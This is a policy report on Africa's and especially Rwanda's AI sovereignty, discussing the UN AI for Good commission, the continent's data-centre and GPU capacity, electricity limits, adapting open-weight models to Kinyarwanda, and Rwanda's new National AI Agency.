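The commission has 44 founding members, The New Times reports. They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and the head of the World Trade Organization, as well as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, and senior executives from Microsoft and Google. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) also lists co-founders of the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere, and policymakers from Namibia and Nigeria. The African Union's infrastructure commissioner, Lerato Mataboge,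 is also a member, according to ITEdgeNews.

Members meet once a year at the Geneva summit and issue "calls to action". The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page lists their three areas of work as public trust in AI, access to infrastructure and skills, and the use of AI on global problems. They have no power over governments or companies. At the launch, Benioff described the commission as "a conversation" and "not a regulatory body".

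A sceptic could object that this conversation ties African policy to foreign suppliers. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Anthropic sells access to models. When these companies help to define Africa's "infrastructure gap", they have an interest in describing it as a shortage of their own products. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, the members also plan to study how the "concentration of compute and data" affects AI. Some of them profit from that concentration. The same plan covers the lack of reliable data in multiple languages, which Kagame does not mention in his speeches on AI.

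At the launch, Kagame argued for working with companies because "neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver" what people expect, according to The New Times. He cited the Broadband Commission, saying that during its 16 years "every continent witnessed more connectivity". That is weak evidence that the commission helped, because connectivity might have risen almost as fast without it. Broadband also creates a different kind of dependence from AI, because a government can take over masts and cables on its own soil if a foreign partner leaves, but not a model that a company runs in Virginia.

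Kagame is right that African governments cannot supply advanced AI alone, and a boycott of Nvidia would leave their researchers with fewer chips. Governments therefore need companies, but that need does not determine the terms. By the standard Kagame set in May, a good partnership leaves an African government able to refuse the next contract. A government could buy from several suppliers, insist on the right to move its data, or require a company to run its model on local servers. The private sector also includes African data centre operators.

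The commission poses a limited risk here because it makes no purchases and has no binding authority. Rwanda's own agreements matter more. In 2026 the government signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic to bring AI into public health, education and government, according to GovInsider's *Africa's biggest AI risk isn't being left behind. It's being misread*. If clinics and schools come to rely on one company's model, changing supplier when the memorandum ends will be costly for Rwanda.

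Axios doubts that the commission's members can agree on concrete goals while countries call for digital sovereignty, and expects them to have more success bringing AI to people who lack internet access. That would return Kagame to the work he has done since 2010.

### The prime minister's three tests

The Geneva speech appears to be Kagame's last substantial statement on AI before December 2026. He used similar language in Paris on 10 September, saying that Africa "intends to be a full participant in this growth", but The New Times reports that he was talking about the space economy. Later that month he sent his prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, to the UN General Assembly in his place.

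Nsengiyumva has spoken more directly about control than Kagame has. Opening a financial technology forum in Kigali on 11 March 2026, he said that Africa should not try to build its financial sovereignty "on rails it does not control", meaning payment infrastructure (Nkurunziza 2026, *Digital Sovereignty*). He also called the data governance that protects financial systems a strategic priority.

In September he applied a similar idea to AI. *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that he set out three questions that he believes determine whether a country is participating in the AI economy. A country that fails these tests is a place where others sell their products. The tests express the Rwandan government's position and can't be quoted as Kagame's words, although they fit his complaint about passive consumers.

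Nsengiyumva seems to have presented them at Unstoppable Africa, a business forum in New York on 20 and 21 September. The draft agenda, Global Africa Business Initiative's *Unstoppable Africa 2026* (2026), describes "sovereign AI" as models, data and computers "governed and substantially owned on African terms". Kagame has not called for that degree of African ownership, and Rwandan law does not require it.

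A test of participation covers more than the usual dispute about data. Whitehead (2026) observes in *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa* that African debates on digital sovereignty have often centred on where data is stored, how it crosses borders and who has authority over it.

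## Africa's computing capacity and local-language AI at the end of 2026

Building AI takes chips, electricity and text in the languages people speak, and Africa is short of all three. According to *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), from the mobile industry trade association GSMA, the continent has 18 per cent of the world's population but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity. That works out to less than one eighteenth of the world average per person. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts the share of capacity at 0.6 per cent, which would make capacity per person one thirtieth of the average, and reports that only 5 per cent of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need.

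Some sources give a higher ceiling for Africa's share of capacity. Meka's *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era* puts it at under 2 per cent and does not explain the difference. That figure may come from counting buildings, as Koné's similar figure does. If African sites are smaller than average, their share of capacity will be lower than their share of buildings.

Data-centre capacity is the electrical power that a site can supply to machines of any kind, including servers that only store bank records, so neither number measures AI compute. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) describes a site near Pretoria with 24 megawatts of power and room for 4,500 racks, the cabinets that hold servers. That is about 5 kilowatts per rack, but a rack of AI chips at a new campus in Lagos can draw up to 100 kilowatts, according to Techpoint Africa. At that rate, the Pretoria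 site could power only 240 racks. Africa's share of AI compute may therefore be well below its share of data-centre capacity, as the estimate of 0.1 per cent quoted around the Kigali summit suggests.

### What is running and what is only announced

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs an "AI factory" in Cape Town. This is a data centre filled with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, reports that the Cape Town factory has more than 2,000 GPUs and that Cassava's AI factories filled up sooner than the company expected. In 2025 Masiyiwa discussed putting 12,000 GPUs in five African facilities. Cassava now hopes to reach 40,000 by 2030, though its South African head, Ziaad Suleman, calls this "an aspiration" that depends on what customers need.

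Cassava does not yet have the money for this, and its funding talks may fail. It wants to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the Middle East and the United States, mostly to buy GPUs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026).

Boyd Chislett, another Cassava executive, said that 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 megawatts (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). That is at least 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the Cape Town chips need roughly 5 megawatts. According to Meka, Microsoft has clusters of 200,000 GPUs, about a hundred times as many as Cassava has in Cape Town. Meka's figure dates from 2025 and the largest sites have grown since, so the gap is probably wider now. India's national AI programme already had 38,000 GPUs, nearly as many as Cassava wants for the whole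 continent by 2030.

Other projects are at very different stages:

- In Egypt, Vodafone Egypt and Cassava launched an AI factory in September 2026 that rents Nvidia GPUs to government bodies and businesses, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*.
- In South Africa, the cloud provider Stratos Lab and two partners announced in August 2026 that they would install more than 400 Nvidia GPUs, as Moyo (2026), in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*, reports. Cassava has space for a 20-megawatt AI factory in Johannesburg but has only proposed it.
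- In Nigeria, Airtel is building a 38-megawatt site in Lagos and has received its first GPUs. Kasi Cloud planned to open the first 5.5 megawatts of its Lagos campus in April 2026, and MTN planned to add GPUs to its Lagos data centre by late 2026, according to Techpoint Africa.
- In Morocco, a consortium that includes Nvidia plans a $1.2 billion site in Casablanca that would start at 40 megawatts and grow to 500, according to The African Mirror. Nvidia confirmed the project in September, as Whitehead (2026), in *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*, reports.
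- In Uganda, Synectics Technologies announced a 100-megawatt site. The Standard's *Africa launches first AI data centre* ran that headline although work had yet to begin.

If each GPU uses 2.5 kilowatts, the first stage in Casablanca could power at most 16,000 GPUs. The full site could power 200,000, as many as one of Microsoft's clusters had in 2025, but the consortium would need more than twelve times as much electricity as for the first stage.

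Rwanda has far less computing capacity. Digitalisation World's *Africa Data Centres to build its first data centre in Kigali, Rwanda* reported that a Cassava subsidiary planned to break ground on a 2-megawatt site in early 2023. It is unclear whether the company built it, and even 2 megawatts would power no more than 800 GPUs. In March 2026, Cassava set out plans for AI factories in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco, but not Rwanda.

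In a newer Rwandan plan, Broadband Systems Corporation and Oman Data Park, a Gulf cloud company, have agreed to develop an "AI-ready" data centre. MEA Tech Watch's *Broadband Systems and Oman Data Park Partner to Develop AI-Ready Data Centre* (2026) does not give its power capacity, number of chips or opening date. UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) reports that universities and start-ups often rent expensive computing from foreign cloud companies, and recommends national or regional compute centres.

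### Electricity

Africa generates only 3 per cent of the world's electricity. South Africa and North Africa have less than 20 per cent of the continent's people but account for 65 per cent of its power, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty*. This helps to explain why so many of the large projects are there.

Limited electricity supply has constrained a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 proposed in Kenya in 2024. Officials acknowledged that the original plan needed more power than the country could dedicate to one site, and the project is on hold, according to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset*.

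South African data-centre operators increasingly buy their own electricity supply. Teraco is developing a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State to serve data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, points out that the electricity still travels over public lines, so a private solar farm adds generation without relieving the transmission network. In May, community groups challenged the American company Equinix's plans for two data centres in Cape Town, which could together need up to 160 megawatts. The groups argued that the applications contained too little information about electricity, water, emissions and backup power.

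### Training, adapting and running a model

How much computing Africa needs depends on what Africans want to do with it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is out of reach. A training run that takes 90 days on 200,000 GPUs would take about 25 years on 2,000 similar ones. A government that trained such a model would control its design, training data and release, but would still depend on foreign chips.

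Adapting an open-weight model is realistic. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, other people can download, run and change the model. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies announced in *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* that it would host Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on its own infrastructure. Developers can fine-tune these models, or train them further on their own examples. An African team that holds its own copy decides what the model learns next and can keep using it if the original developer loses interest. But the copy will become outdated, and getting a better one depends on somebody abroad publishing new weights.

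African sites can also run trained models, though a popular service needs chips around the clock and the Cape Town site is already full. How much control this gives African users depends on the model. If a Rwandan clinic runs an open-weight model on a server in Kigali, its patients' records can stay in the country and no foreign company can withdraw the model. Cassava's platform also offers models from Anthropic and Google, according to TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour*. Such companies rarely share their models' weights, so requests to these models probably go to servers that Cassava does not control.

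Cassava is an example of mixed control. It is an African company with data centres in Africa, but it buys its GPUs from Nvidia, which also owns part of the company.

### Teaching a model Kinyarwanda

To get an open-weight model with 8 billion weights to answer patients in Kinyarwanda, a team in Kigali would first need text in that language, such as news, schoolbooks and health leaflets. According to GSMA, fewer than 0.1 per cent of online resources are in African languages, while 53 per cent are in English.

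A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers usually build that list from mostly English text. Kinyarwanda can express a whole sentence in one word, such as *ndagukunda*, "I love you", which the model may split into several unfamiliar pieces. The same message then takes more computing than in English. Developers can add common Kinyarwanda pieces to the list, but the model has to learn what they mean.

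The team then continues training the model on Kinyarwanda text. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The team mixes in some English, because a model trained only on a new language can lose skills it had. Next, Kinyarwanda speakers write questions with good answers, and nurses check the medical ones. Training on these teaches the model to answer a patient instead of continuing her sentence. Finally, the team tests the model on questions that were not in its training data.

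Low-rank adaptation reduces the computing capacity needed to fine-tune a model by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. One part of the model might be a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million numbers. The team leaves this table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is a full-sized table of corrections to add to the original. The two smaller tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1 per cent as many as the original.

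Even without this shortcut, training needs little computing. Ordinary training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so training a model with 8 billion weights on a billion tokens requires 4.8 × 10^19 calculations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would finish in about 33 hours. A project a hundred times larger, with a bigger model and repeated trials, would occupy all of Cassava's Cape Town GPUs for less than two hours. Projects of this kind are likely to run short of text and skilled people before they run short of chips.

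### What Rwandan developers lack

Rwandan developer Jean Marc Ntirushwa's company makes Incuti AI, a language model that converts handwriting into digital text for Kinyarwanda speakers. He told The New Times in August 2026 that public and private institutions often refuse to share paper documents because they are confidential. Some refusals will be justified, since a hospital should not hand over patients' files just because Kinyarwanda text is scarce. But a ministry could release old leaflets and textbooks at little risk.

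The second shortage is of people. In an opinion article in June, Carl Mabuka, who helps to run a software company, said he had listed everyone in Kigali who could fine-tune a model to Kinyarwanda and make it sound natural. He found two people, and neither had free time that year. Mabuka admits that his company would gain from a larger pool of talent, and his list was not a formal survey. Still, it complicates Kagame's remark in April 2025 that Africa already has the experts it needs. Mabuka says a good Rwandan engineer can earn about three times the local rate by working remotely for a German company, so Africa may well have the experts, but they may be working for employers abroad.

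Developers also want cheaper electricity, more funding and data centres in Rwanda. Samuel Mizero, who founded the coding-tool company UMVA AI, already runs servers where Rwandans can store data, but says he needs money and partners to expand his model.

The quality of the local models is harder to judge. A teacher in Nyagatare told the same newspaper that they are "far more affordable than international alternatives" and that UMVA AI had improved his coding. Neither he nor the two founders gave test scores. Two commentators in GovInsider, one of them a Rwandan diplomat, cite Stanford research that found large language models perform worse in low-resource languages, which have too little digital text for ordinary training. A local model would not necessarily do better, because it starts with the same shortage of text, and a far larger foreign model might still write better Kinyarwanda. A fair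 test would give both models the same unseen tasks and have native speakers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Commercial incentives also affect which languages AI companies support. Cassava Technologies plans to start with Swahili and then add languages such as Zulu and Afrikaans, according to its *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. Companies have less reason to invest in Kinyarwanda, which has far fewer speakers than Swahili, so the Rwandan government may have to pay for that work.

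### The Scaling Hub and the National AI Agency

Rwanda's best-funded AI programme mainly funds applications. The Gates Foundation has raised its support for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub from $7.5 million to $17.5 million (about 25 billion Rwandan francs), and the government planned to begin the work in 2026, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The whole grant is less than 2 per cent of what Cassava hopes to raise. The hub's projects include forecasts of medical supplies, AI-assisted diagnosis in maternal health and learning assessments for schools. One would let rural patients consult doctors and receive prescriptions in Kinyarwanda by text message, chat or voice, according to fundsforNGOs (2025). This could help patients even if Rwanda owns no GPUs.

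On 8 June 2026 a cabinet meeting chaired by Kagame approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, The New Times reported. A month later, in Geneva, he called for more accessible computing power. Paula Ingabire, the technology minister, told The New Times that Rwanda's AI work was spread over several institutions and that "readiness is not the same as delivery". She wants the agency to speed up projects, attract talent and investment, and address the shortages of usable data and computing. The centre that co-hosted the Kigali summit will continue to work on policy.

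Esther Kunda, a senior official in Ingabire's ministry, said in August that the agency would arrange shared computing for researchers and start-ups, so that companies would not each have to buy their own. She called access to high-performance computing one of the biggest constraints on small companies. A single adaptation costs little, but a start-up also has to experiment and serve its users every day. When Mabuka wrote in June, the government had not published a budget, timetable or staffing plan for the agency.

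Cabinet also approved a Rwanda Institute of Computing, with degrees in AI and cybersecurity from September 2026, according to KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026). If its graduates stay, they could add to Mabuka's list in a few years.

### Can Africa govern AI that it does not own?

The Institute for Security Studies warns that "Africa risks regulating AI it doesn't own, from infrastructure it cannot build". It estimates that the continent needs $130 billion to $170 billion of infrastructure investment a year and gets about $80 billion. Closing the energy gap alone would cost $64 billion a year by 2030. Data centres also compete with other uses for electricity. Gomera (2025) writes in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* that a mid-sized data centre consumes as much as 50,000 homes.

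The point about ownership is weaker than the point about cost. Governments regulate many things they do not make. Rwanda, for example, can ban an unsafe imported medicine without owning a drug factory. But an AI company could find it easier to leave a small market than to obey its rules, and a regulator without its own engineers or computers would struggle to check the company's claims about a model.

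Pooling computing capacity would lower the cost and give small countries more bargaining power. Baru (2026), in *East Africa*, proposes Kenya as a hub for Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda and Ethiopia. If Rwanda bought 5 per cent of a regional site as large as Cassava's in Cape Town, it would have 100 GPUs, or 876,000 GPU-hours a year. That would cover more than 250 of the larger adaptation projects described above, although Rwanda would probably use most of those hours to run models. It could keep copies of the weights in Kigali and move them if the partnership failed. Using patient records at the regional site would require a data embassy or the regulator's permission.

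The plan has two weaknesses. Suleman says Africa has no single mechanism to connect its networks, computing and policies, and Kenya, the proposed hub, could not find enough power for Microsoft and G42. Experts in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) favour smaller sites, which may suit the region better because adapting and running models does not require 200,000 chips in one place. Several countries could each host a modest site and share computing time.

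Commentators disagree more about whether foreign money is compatible with control. The Institute for Security Studies says investment from within Africa is the only path to meaningful sovereignty. TechCabal describes a mixed strategy, in which governments seek foreign capital but keep more control over data, computing and intellectual property. Meka similarly suggests leasing computing from global companies under strict local governance while Africa builds its own. The mixed strategy is more realistic, given the sums involved, but whether it preserves control depends on the contracts. Awonusi wants governments to publish the terms of large deals and to require new power generation, investment in the shared grid and real local access to the computers. A government that wants control should also insist on a reserved share of the chips and the right to keep the site running if the investor leaves.

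Kenya's experience suggests that such terms are hard to win. Its talks with Microsoft and G42 about a data centre had stalled by May 2026 over requests for guaranteed capacity payments, which could have left the public paying for computers that too few customers used. Kenya has so far avoided those payments but remains without the data centre.
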